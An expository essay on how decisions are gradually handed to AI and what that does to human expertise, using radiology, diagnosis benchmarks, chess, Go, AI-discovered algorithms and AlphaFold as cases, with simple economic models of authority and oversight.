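# Handing decisions to AI step by step, and what happens to human expertise

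## The basic ideas of delegation, authority and expertise

Delegation means letting another person or a machine make a choice that one could have made oneself. Managers delegate to staff and patients delegate to doctors, and people now delegate a growing number of choices to artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work that used to need human thought. The handover is usually gradual. A machine usually starts by giving advice, later does the work subject to somebody's approval, and in some cases ends up acting alone. Meanwhile, the people who used to do the work practise it less, and may become unable to notice when the machine is wrong or to take over if it fails. Most of the terms used to discuss this come from economics and from human-factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines.

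### From advice to full control

A radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and has to decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. At first she works alone. Then the hospital buys software that marks suspicious areas on the image. She still makes the decision herself, so the machine only gives advice. A later version writes the whole report, but nothing goes out until she signs it, which is human approval. Next, the report goes out after an hour unless she stops it, which gives her a veto. The difference matters most on a busy day, because if she does nothing, the machine's report goes out under a veto but not under approval. Finally, the software sends the report and no radiologist looks at the scan, which is full machine control.

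Parts of this sequence already exist. The company Aidoc has built a tool that drafts preliminary report text for chest X-rays. The US Food and Drug Administration has given it a status that speeds up review but is not yet permission to sell it (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Software from the firm Vara is further along. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes a European certificate, obtained in September 2026, that allows the software to report on normal breast screening exams in 32 countries with no direct review by a radiologist. A British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing whether software can replace the second of the two people who now read each mammogram (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). This trial is harder to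 place in the sequence because a person still reads every scan while software does the other reader's job.

All of this counts as automation. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines the term as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation in 1978, and most later writers cite the 2000 version by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. At level 1 the person gets no help. The computer offers a full list of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives her a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. It reports everything to her at level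 7, only what she asks about at level 8, only what its own program selects at level 9, and nothing at level 10.

A single scale of automation is too coarse for most real systems, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It is therefore vague to say that a hospital "has automated" mammography, since the software might do nearly all of the analysis while the radiologist makes every choice and a clerk posts every letter.

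### Prediction and judgement

The four functions separate a task from a decision. A task is a piece of work, such as finding the lumps in an image. A decision is a choice between actions, such as whether to put a needle into one of them. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), an economics paper, makes a similar distinction within a decision, between prediction and judgement. Prediction is using known information to generate new information, and judgement is working out what each action would be worth in each situation that might arise. In symbols, a person chooses an action x and receives a payoff u(x, θ), where θ is a state of the world that she cannot see. Prediction gives the probability of each θ, and judgement supplies the function u.

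Their medical example is a liver scan. The machine reports a mass with a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Whether to do a biopsy also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a needless biopsy does 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer does 20. A biopsy then has an expected harm of about 0.67 and doing nothing about 6.7, so the doctor should do the biopsy. Now suppose the patient is very frail and could not have cancer treatment anyway, so missing the cancer does only 1 unit of harm. The prediction is the same, but doing nothing now has an expected harm of 0.33, so the doctor should leave the mass alone.

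The distinction matters because it bears on whether a machine substitutes for people, reducing demand for their work, or complements them, making their work more valuable. Agrawal and colleagues recount how the spreadsheet did both, taking over the recalculation that had filled bookkeepers' days and making accountants and analysts far more productive. In their model, better prediction likewise raises the value of human judgement, provided the judgement is not too difficult. But they assume that only humans can judge, because an AI had no way to work out what people value. That assumption was fair in 2019 but is weaker now. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, the same economists, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), treated generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, as supplying some judgement as well.

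Even when a machine only predicts, its value depends on the people who use it. Bryan and Gans (2026), in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, argue that when people combine a prediction with their own checks and other sources, training the machine for the greatest overall accuracy is generally not the best policy.

Some fields consist mostly of prediction and others mostly of judgement. Structure prediction, an example of the first kind, means computing a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence, without an experiment. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predict the shape, and biologists decide which proteins to look at and what to do with the results. Wargaming is an example of the second kind. In a wargame, players make decisions in a simulated conflict and see the consequences. Armed forces use wargames to try out a course of action, meaning a military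 plan with a sequence of moves to reach a commander's aim. The players have to judge what each gain or loss would be worth.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave economists terms for two kinds of authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, while real authority is effective control over what is decided and tends to lie with whoever has the information. A radiologist has formal authority over the decision about a mammogram for as long as the report needs her signature, but she may not have real authority over it.

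Aghion and Tirole's model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who works under her. At the start, neither knows which of several projects is best. Both study the question, and the principal finds the answer with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal finds the answer, she picks her own favourite. If she does not, and the agent has a proposal, she accepts it, because choosing blindly might well be worse. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. The agent then has real authority without formal authority, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

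The model was about companies, but it can also be applied with the radiologist as the principal and the software as the agent. Leaving aside her own effort, her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, where B is the value to her of her best option and α is the fraction of B that she gets on average when the agent's preferred option is chosen. Suppose that the software always has a proposal (e = 1) and that α is 0.95. A radiologist who works out one case in ten for herself (E = 0.1) gets 0.1B + 0.9 × 0.95B = 0.955B. If she worked out every case, she would get B, which is less than 5% more for ten times as many cases. With poor software, say α = 0.5, working out one case in ten would give her only 0.55B, and working out every case would improve her result by about four-fifths. So the better the software, the less she gains from checking a case herself, and the more sensible it is to sign without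 checking. Real authority then passes to the software even though no rule has changed.

An overloaded principal also has little time for each matter, so she endorses proposals she would have rejected had she studied them. Urgency has a similar effect. In a version of the model where every delay costs money, the principal checks less carefully when the deadline is shorter, and does not check at all if α is high enough. Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who lets the agent go ahead and steps in afterwards, at a cost. She reverses a decision only if the loss from it is larger than the cost of reversing it, so smaller mistakes stand. A radiologist who reviews the machine's reports a week after they went out is in much the same position, since calling back a woman who has already had an all-clear letter is expensive and distressing.

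The comparison with a human subordinate fails in one respect. In the original model, subordinates work harder at finding good projects when their boss interferes less, because they expect to get their way. Software's performance does not drop when a doctor overrules it, so a radiologist gains only her own time by not checking it.

Unlike the AI's effort, the human's can depend on who has the final say. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) rebuilds the model with an employer who gives the final say either to a worker or to an AI that finds the employer's best option with probability E. The worker's effort falls as E rises, whoever has the final say. Having the final say makes the worker try harder, but only to the extent that the worker and the employer want different things. If they want exactly the same thing, the worker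 is content with whatever the AI finds, and having the final say adds no effort. So if a doctor and a hospital both want the right diagnosis, as one hopes, the model implies that giving the doctor the final say won't make the doctor try harder.

A decent AI can even be worse than none if the worker makes less effort because of it. In the simplest version of the model by Athey and colleagues, where the worker's and employer's interests are fully aligned, the worker's chance of finding the answer is 1 − E, where E is the AI's chance of success. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the employer gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75% of the best possible result, whereas the worker alone would have achieved all of it. The example is extreme, since few workers are infallible on their own, and the result depends on how sharply effort responds to the AI. But it shows that adding a better predictor to a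 human need not produce a better decision.

Real authority is hard to measure. One measure Aghion and Tirole suggest is how often the principal overrules the agent. When the agent is a machine, this count is ambiguous, because a radiologist who never overrules the software may be checking carefully and agreeing, or may have stopped looking. A careful radiologist and an inattentive one would decide differently only in the cases that the software gets wrong.

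From here on, oversight means checking a machine's decisions with the ability and the power to correct them. Formal authority provides the power but not the ability.

### What expertise consists of

Expertise is the ability to do a task reliably well, including in unusual cases. Some of it can be written in a textbook, but much of it is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what a practitioner can do but cannot fully state. Agrawal and colleagues point out that people are good at recognising familiar faces but would struggle to explain how. For decades this held computers back, because programmers could write down only the rules that experts could tell them. Machine learning avoids this problem by working from examples, such as many photographs with names attached. The resulting program has the skill, but a trainee cannot learn it by reading the program. Nor can a hospital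 preserve the tacit part of mammogram reading in a manual, so it has to keep staff who read mammograms.

Such knowledge grows through practice, but practice teaches little without feedback. An article in Harvard Business Review (2026) says judgement has historically developed through hands-on responsibility, repetition and learning from outcomes. In breast screening, the feedback is uneven. A radiologist who calls a woman back soon learns from a biopsy whether the recall was right, but one who misses a cancer may not find out for years, if at all.

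The later paper by Agrawal and colleagues divides expertise into three parts. Implementation skill is the ability to carry out the work, opportunity judgement is the ability to see where something can be improved, and payoff judgement is knowing which action suits a given situation. In their example, a physician's diagnostic accuracy depends on skill multiplied by effort, and an AI tool adds a fixed amount. With the tool, the physician puts in less effort, but the diagnosis still becomes more accurate. They conclude that such tools replace implementation skill, always make opportunity judgement more valuable, and generally make payoff judgement more valuable too.

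The example treats the physician's skill as a fixed number that does not shrink when effort falls, and it leaves out how the physician acquired that skill. Both omissions matter when judging whether experts would benefit from giving up the routine part of their work and keeping the interesting part. According to the Harvard Business Review article, people acquire judgement by doing the basic work that the machine now takes over. If this is right, basic work and judgement can be separated in a single decision, but perhaps not over a career. This is an argument about how organisations train people, and evidence is needed to establish how far it holds in practice.

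### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and giving it up

Deskilling is the decline of a person's skill through lack of practice. It concerns unaided performance, meaning how well someone does the task without the machine. A radiologist's results with her software may improve every year while her unaided performance falls, and nobody will notice the decline unless she works without the software. Some historians and economists also use the word for a change in jobs, in which an employer redesigns the work so that people with less training can do it for lower pay. The two often occur together, but a job can come to require less skill without the person doing it losing any.

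Never-skilling is the failure of beginners to acquire a skill because a machine does the work that would have taught it. No individual's skill declines, so testing the same person twice will not reveal it. Researchers have to compare people who trained with the machine with people who trained before it was introduced. Matt Beane, a management researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes how this happens in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*. AI lets senior engineers work faster, but the same systems can harm younger workers, who benefit from collaborating with experts.

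Losing a job is also different from losing expertise. The same article mentions archers who lost their work to gunpowder and scribes who lost theirs to the printing press. Scribes could still write skilfully after their customers had gone, but a radiologist might keep her job, her salary and her right to sign reports while losing the skill that her signature is supposed to certify.

People also drop skills on purpose, often with good reason. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, proposes in Communications of the ACM that society settle on certain "non-negotiable" skills, such as verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information, which implies that people could choose to give up others. Such a choice is deliberate only if somebody has considered the skill as a whole, which delegating one case at a time does not require. In *When Autonomy Breaks*,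 Krook (2025) imagines a future AI that acts in humanity's best interests and decides better than people do. Each act of outsourcing is then reasonable, because deciding for oneself would bring a worse result, but people gradually lose the capacity to decide without anyone having chosen that outcome. This AI is hypothetical and far more capable than one that reads mammograms, but a radiology department could lose its expertise in the same way by delegating one scan at a time.

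A department that planned to leave the reading of mammograms to AI would at least have to choose a fallback, meaning people or methods able to do the task if the machine fails or is withdrawn. A few radiologists who still read scans unaided would work, and so might a second program from another supplier, provided it did not fail for the same reason as the first. A fallback differs from oversight because an overseer has to catch errors while everything seems to be working, whereas a fallback has to take over the whole task once everyone knows that something is wrong.

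## When people stop doing a task that a machine does better

People don't necessarily stop doing a task when a machine does it better. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since 1997 and people still play chess, though hardly anyone still adds long columns of figures by hand. People usually hand over a task completely only when the machine is better and cheaper, those who rely on the result trust it, the rules permit it, and a person working alongside the machine adds nothing to its output.

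### The conditions for stopping

A machine's speed can make up for lower accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) discusses a test of AI on meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies and requires someone to copy figures out of every paper. Eight language models together took less than an hour to extract hundreds of thousands of data points. A person would have needed an estimated 6,500 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. But the models' accuracy ranged from high to low depending on what they had to extract. A team that could never put three years into copying might accept this for a first survey of a field, but not for a review that doctors will use to set drug doses. It could also give the models only the items they get right and do the rest itself.

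Trust depends on what people believe about a machine, so they may trust it before the evidence justifies it or only long after. Permission tends to cover one narrow task at a time. For example, the certificate for Vara's software covers only normal mammograms.

Even when a machine does a task better than any person, a person and the machine together may do it better still, because the person may catch some of the machine's errors. As long as that is true, removing the person makes the results worse, and whoever runs the work has to decide whether the saving is worth that.

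### Comparative advantage

Even if a machine is better at everything, it can make sense for people to keep some of the work because of comparative advantage. The economist David Ricardo used this idea in 1817 to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even when one produces everything more efficiently. The best division of work depends on how much of one thing each side gives up to do another.

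Suppose a hospital has one machine and one doctor, each working ten hours a day. In an hour, the machine can read 100 scans or write 20 treatment plans, and the doctor can read 10 scans or write 10 plans. The hospital needs 100 plans a day and wants as many scans read as possible. If the machine writes the plans, it spends five hours on them and reads 500 scans in the other five. The doctor reads 100, for a total of 600. If the doctor writes the plans, she spends all day on them and the machine reads 1,000 scans. The hospital gets more scans read when the doctor writes the plans, even though the machine writes them twice as fast, because the machine could read five scans in the time it takes to write a plan, while the doctor could read only one.

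This works because the machine's time is scarce. If the hospital can rent a second machine for $2 an hour, that machine will write all 100 plans in five hours for $10. The doctor's ten hours of writing plans are then worth $10 to the hospital. She still has a comparative advantage in writing plans, but no doctor would work for $1 an hour. Software is easy to copy, so its time is scarce only if computing power is. Comparative advantage therefore implies that people will have something useful to do, but not that it will pay a living wage.

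The example also assumes that her plans are as good as the machine's. If they were worse, the hospital would have to weigh the harm to patients against the 400 extra scans.

### Human and machine teams in chess

Comparative advantage concerns how to divide tasks between people and machines, but they can also work on the same task together. Chess players have tried this for longer than almost anyone. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov proposed letting each player consult a computer during the game. In 1998 he played such a match against Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. This time they drew 3–3. Both players could use a computer to catch tactical mistakes, so Kasparov's superior calculation mattered much less.

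In 2005 the website Playchess held a chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers. They were skilled at running the programs, comparing their recommendations and making them search deeper in critical positions. Programs at that time calculated short sequences almost perfectly but were weaker at long-term planning, so a person could still see things they missed.

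The human contribution shrank over the next decade or so, though no single match marked its end and any date is approximate. By the middle of the 2010s, faster computers and better programs had removed most of the advantage of human help. The neural-network programs that followed, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaZero in 2017, were strong at the long-term planning that people had been supplying. Someone who overrules a top program today nearly always makes the move worse. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the main international federation allows programs, almost every game at the highest level now ends in a draw.

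### Whether adding a person still helps

A person who improves a machine's accuracy by reviewing its answers can start to reduce it as the machine gets better, even if her own skill stays the same. Suppose the machine is right with probability p, and she corrects a fraction h of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction f of its right ones. Her review changes the accuracy by (1 − p)h − pf, so it helps only if h/f is greater than p/(1 − p). If the machine is right 90% of the time, she has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 99%, she has to be more than 99 times as likely.

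In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, using a method they had registered in advance. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared performance using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, the combination scored 0.23 below whichever of the two was better alone, a small but statistically significant loss. It did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, so Martech Zone, a marketing site, was wrong to report that combinations did worse than "either working alone". An organisation that gave its staff an AI tool would therefore typically have improved its results, but it would have done better still by finding out whether the staff or the AI was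 better and using only that one.

The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, adding people made the result worse (g = −0.54). In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people using the AI 69%. The designer Josh Clark comments on this pattern that poor performers make poor supervisors (Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*). In an experiment on identifying birds, by contrast, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, because these people knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong. The type of task also mattered. MIT Sloan, the business school where the three researchers work, lists creating content among the tasks where combinations are most likely to succeed.

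The AI systems in these experiments are now badly out of date, so the averages are mainly of historical interest. The split is more likely to last, because it follows from the arithmetic. If it does, adding a person will help with fewer tasks as machines overtake people in more of them.

More recent work suggests that how people's and machines' answers are combined also matters. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study, published in 2025, of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made for over 2,100 written cases. Groups containing both people and models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and models made systematically different errors that tended to cancel out. Adding one model to a group of people improved accuracy, as did adding people to a group of models. The doctors and models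 diagnosed the cases separately, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards, so no doctor could be swayed by a model's answer or overrule a correct one. A hospital that wanted this benefit would have to ask its doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the machine's, which takes more of their time than asking them to approve it. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Better models make fewer errors for people to correct, so it is unclear whether mixed groups would still be more accurate.

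### Why physicians still decide

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The test simulated 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system and the physicians had to ask questions, order tests and decide when they knew enough to name a diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system was right in 83% of cases. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

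The newer study let doctors use references, which addresses an objection to an earlier version of the test. In 2025 Microsoft reported that its system had solved 85% of the cases and a panel of 21 doctors only 19.9%, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that Microsoft had barred the doctors from using search engines or textbooks, or consulting colleagues. In the newer study, the references closed less than a quarter of the gap. The comparison still favours the machine because the physicians were generalists working alone, and hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or teams.

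Physicians probably remain in charge for reasons other than price. Much of the ability of Microsoft's system comes from general-purpose models that any hospital can buy. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the difficult cases with a short, simple prompt, and Microsoft's system added only about four points, according to the Ukrainian report *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnoses in Complex Cases* (Sizov, 2026).

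Trust is a bigger obstacle. The study used simulated patients, so it could not show whether the system's diagnoses would improve anyone's health. The lead was also narrower in a test that used real emergency cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. That model, o1, was already old, which may explain the narrower lead as much as the use of real patients does. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary of the same study for clinicians, advised them to use such models for second opinions until researchers had tested them prospectively, on new patients as they arrive. Physicians may also still be able to help before the final diagnosis. Another study from spring 2026 found that language models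 were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at differential diagnosis, which is listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms (HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026)).

Even researchers testing these systems on patients keep doctors in charge. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Sizov explains that every patient will get the usual care from doctors. Those who agree will also talk to the AI, and the researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. When Google tested its diagnostic system AMIE during real patient visits, physicians supervised the conversations live.

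In most countries, only a licensed professional may prescribe most medicines, and an injured patient can sue that person or the hospital. Lawmakers could change these rules if the trials go well, but better diagnosis would not settle who should choose the treatment, because that choice also depends on how much a patient would put up with for a chance of a longer life. The information scientist Kevin Crowston argues in Communications of the ACM that some decisions must remain with humans, particularly those that affect other people. This is a moral position, so evidence about accuracy cannot refute it. If lawmakers adopt it, physicians will keep formal authority over treatment however good the machines become.

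### New algorithms from an AI

Nobody needs a licence to do theoretical computer science, and researchers in the field have handed over a larger part of their work to AI. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. An engineer might use one to join towns with as little cable as possible. The algorithm runs in linear time, so doubling the size of the network roughly doubles the running time, and it makes no random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this a huge problem that had been open for decades, and says his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent roughly two years on it (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

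Khanna and his co-authors wrote that the main ideas came entirely from an AI, OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

So the three authors handed over the part of the job that most people would call creative and kept the checking and explaining. The AI was clearly better at finding the idea, since specialists had failed to find it for decades. But the authors were not ready to rely on the argument without checking it, and they evidently thought they could make it easier to follow.

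Other AI proofs from the same autumn also needed a lot of explaining. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. A computer had checked this proof and some of the others, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of them yet. Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards a proof of the conjecture, found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without an AI's help.

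Researchers may soon hand some of the explaining to AI too. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem that cites the spanning tree algorithm, acknowledges help with the writing from two AI models, Gemini Neon and GPT Sol.

The new spanning tree algorithm will save almost no time in practice. The best earlier method without random choices took time proportional to n α(n), where n is the size of the network and α(n) grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. Researchers wanted to know whether a linear algorithm exists and, if so, why it works. A proof that nobody understands would answer only the first question, so people have a good reason to keep simplifying proofs they did not discover.

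### Go after AlphaGo

Go is a board game that professionals in China, Japan and South Korea play for a living. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Lee retired in 2019 and gave the machines' superiority as a reason, but most professionals kept playing, and their play improved. If the purpose of playing were to produce good moves, they would have had good reason to stop. Programs play better than any human, they are free to download, and players trust them. No rule prevents anyone from using them at home, and a human partner would only make their moves worse.

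Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the improvement in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They used a Go program stronger than any human to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have made. The smaller the difference, the better the player's decision. According to Scientific American, the quality of human decisions stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017.

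Players also became more inventive. They departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game, and their new moves were better than before. Until AlphaGo, new moves had contributed less to the quality of play, on average, than familiar ones. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

Memorisation could explain part of the rise. Professionals study with programs much like the one that scored their play, so a player who had memorised the openings a program rates highly would score well without understanding them. The study also has no comparison group of professionals who never saw a program. But the rise came after 66 years with little change, and its timing fits an effect of AI. Players also cannot consult a program during a tournament game, so they could use whatever they had learned from the programs without help.

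Go players could benefit from a better machine in this way because they kept playing. They play because they enjoy it and because other people enjoy watching them compete, and a machine cannot replace them for either purpose. They were not employed to supply good moves, which anyone can now get from a laptop.

A patient with a fever wants the right diagnosis and may not care who makes it. If she doesn't, she has no reason to want a doctor to make it once a machine is better, cheaper, trusted and permitted, and a doctor adds nothing. Other work is worth doing for what it teaches. A calculator does long division faster than a child, and nobody needs the child's answers after the lesson, but the child does it to learn how numbers work.

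The same piece of work can serve more than one of these purposes. When a trainee radiologist reads a hundred normal mammograms, the hospital gets a hundred reports and the trainee learns what a normal breast looks like. If software can supply the reports, a hospital that counts only those will see a pure saving and may not notice that it has also stopped training a radiologist.

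## Protein structure prediction, where the computation was handed over and the experiment was not

In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold2 began to predict many protein structures about as accurately as experiments can determine them. Researchers soon abandoned most of the older, partly manual prediction methods. But they kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, even though most biologists want a structure only to understand a disease or design a drug, and could now often get one from the program.

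A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein's surface, so a chemist who knows the pocket's shape can look for molecules that fit. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but working out the protein's shape from that order is hard.

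### Finding a structure by experiment

The most common experimental method is X-ray crystallography. Researchers put the gene for the protein into a host such as a bacterium, which makes the protein. They purify it, try to grow crystals from it, fire X-rays at a crystal and work out the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. Any of these steps can fail. According to Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, one structure takes months to years and costs around $100,000 or more. Even the Protein Structure Initiative, which tried to do this work in bulk from 2000 to 2017, produced finished structures for fewer than 3% of its chosen proteins, as Mohnen and Gans (2026) report in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*. After five decades, the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where laboratories deposit their structures, covered less than 0.1%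 of the proteins with known sequences.

One technical difficulty mattered a great deal for the use of AI. An X-ray detector measures how strong each scattered wave is but not its phase (where the wave is in its cycle), and researchers need both to calculate a structure. In molecular replacement, the usual solution, they take the missing phases from a template, a similar protein whose structure is known, and then correct that structure until it fits their own measurements. As a rule of thumb, the template has to share at least 30% of its sequence with the new protein, so researchers working on a protein with no known relatives often had to use slower methods.

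### Predicting a structure before AlphaFold2

A computer cannot try every shape. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. At 10^13 shapes a second, trying them all would take 10^34 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

Experts therefore looked for shortcuts. If a related protein had a known structure, they based their prediction on it, and much of the skill was in choosing the right relative and aligning the two sequences correctly. Some of this knowledge was tacit. The computational biologist Joe Greener (2025) recalls a time when the Protein Data Bank was getting so big that only people like Alexey Murzin, who helped to classify the known structures into families, could keep it all in their heads. If there was no known structure to build on, programs such as Rosetta assembled a chain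 from short fragments and searched for the arrangement with the lowest energy, which is usually the one a real protein adopts.

Amateurs could help with that search. In 2008 researchers at the University of Washington released Foldit, a computer game in which players pull and twist a protein on the screen and score points as its energy falls. Players sometimes saw that a chain had to unfold before it could fold better, a move that programs tended to avoid because it made the score worse at first. Their best-known success came in 2011, with a monkey-virus enzyme whose structure crystallographers had failed to solve for more than a decade. Within three weeks, players produced a model good enough to use as a template for molecular replacement, which allowed the crystallographers to solve the structure.

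Most Foldit predictions were much less impressive. For one protein in a blind test, Foldit Wiki lists a player's entry that scored about 42 out of 100 and ranked 265th of 369. The best professional group scored 65.98 and the best fully automatic program 66.22, so on that protein, at least, human intervention already no longer gave an advantage.

The test was the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has taken place every two years since 1994. Laboratories about to publish a protein's structure give CASP its sequence, predictors submit models, and independent assessors compare the models with the experimental result. To calculate the main score, GDT_TS, assessors lay the model over the experimental structure, find the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and average the four percentages (an ångström is about the width of a hydrogen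 atom). A model with 60%, 80%, 90% and 98% of its amino acids within those distances scores 82. Assessors had long treated a model that scored 90 as being as accurate as an experimental result.

For years, progress was slow. Hill and Stein report that the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018. Foldit players did not take part that year, as they noted in spvincent's forum thread *CASP results*. In 2020, AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90. According to Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024), some of those watching had spent their entire careers trying to make such predictions incrementally better.

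### How AlphaFold2 works

AlphaFold2 begins by searching databases for the protein's evolutionary relatives, meaning similar sequences from other organisms. It lines them up in a table with one row for each sequence and one column for each position in the chain. Columns that change together are a clue to the protein's shape. Suppose positions 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein, where a positive charge on one attracts a negative charge on the other. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 20 weakens the protein unless another mutation reverses the charge at position 75. The two positions therefore tend to change together over millions of years, even though they are far apart along the chain.

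A neural network then works on this table and on another that has an entry for every pair of positions. Over 48 rounds, it uses each table to improve the other. It also adjusts the pair entries in groups of three, because if position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. The last part of the network treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece and calculates its position and orientation. The program feeds the result back through the network several times before giving a final structure.

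The network learned the rules that connect the tables to the shape without anyone writing them down. It learned them from the experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank and from its own most confident predictions for proteins that had no experimental structure.

The program gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called the pLDDT, which estimates how well the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours would match an experiment. Users generally trust scores above 90 for fine detail and treat anything below 70 with caution. A very low score often marks a stretch of the chain that has no fixed shape. A separate score estimates how accurately the program has placed parts of the protein relative to one another, which matters because two parts can each be right while the angle between them is wrong.

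These scores make it much easier to delegate sensibly, since a biologist can accept the confident parts of a prediction and check the rest. But the confident parts can still be wrong. Hill and Stein cite work by the crystallographer Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues, who compared about 100 predicted and experimental structures and found that about 10% of the amino acids placed with very high confidence were meaningfully misplaced. Two crystal structures of the same protein also disagree in places, but about half as often.

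A score of 80 for the contact between two proteins also does not mean that the contact has an 80% chance of being right. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts such scores into probabilities by fitting a curve that can only rise as the score rises. Fitting the curve requires cases where the right answer is already known, so the confidence scores also have to be calibrated against experimental results.

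### What happened to the experiments

In July 2021 DeepMind released the program and put 365,000 predicted structures online, including almost every human protein. A year later the collection exceeded 200 million. Hill and Stein used this release to study whether AI replaced experimental work. They began with all 234,092 structures in the Protein Data Bank up to March 2025 and removed Covid-19 proteins, molecules other than proteins, and near-identical structures that the same team had deposited together. They also left out the most recent year, because a laboratory can keep a structure private for up to 12 months. That left 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024.

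Laboratories deposited structures at the same rate after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021 as before it, or slightly faster. The number of papers reporting new structures also held steady, even in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. Over 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the period were based on data collected after the release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects.

Experimenters kept busy without shifting much toward proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly, where their comparative advantage is greatest. Hill and Stein looked up the program's average confidence for each protein that laboratories solved. It fell by only about one point after the release, compared with a variation of more than ten points from protein to protein.

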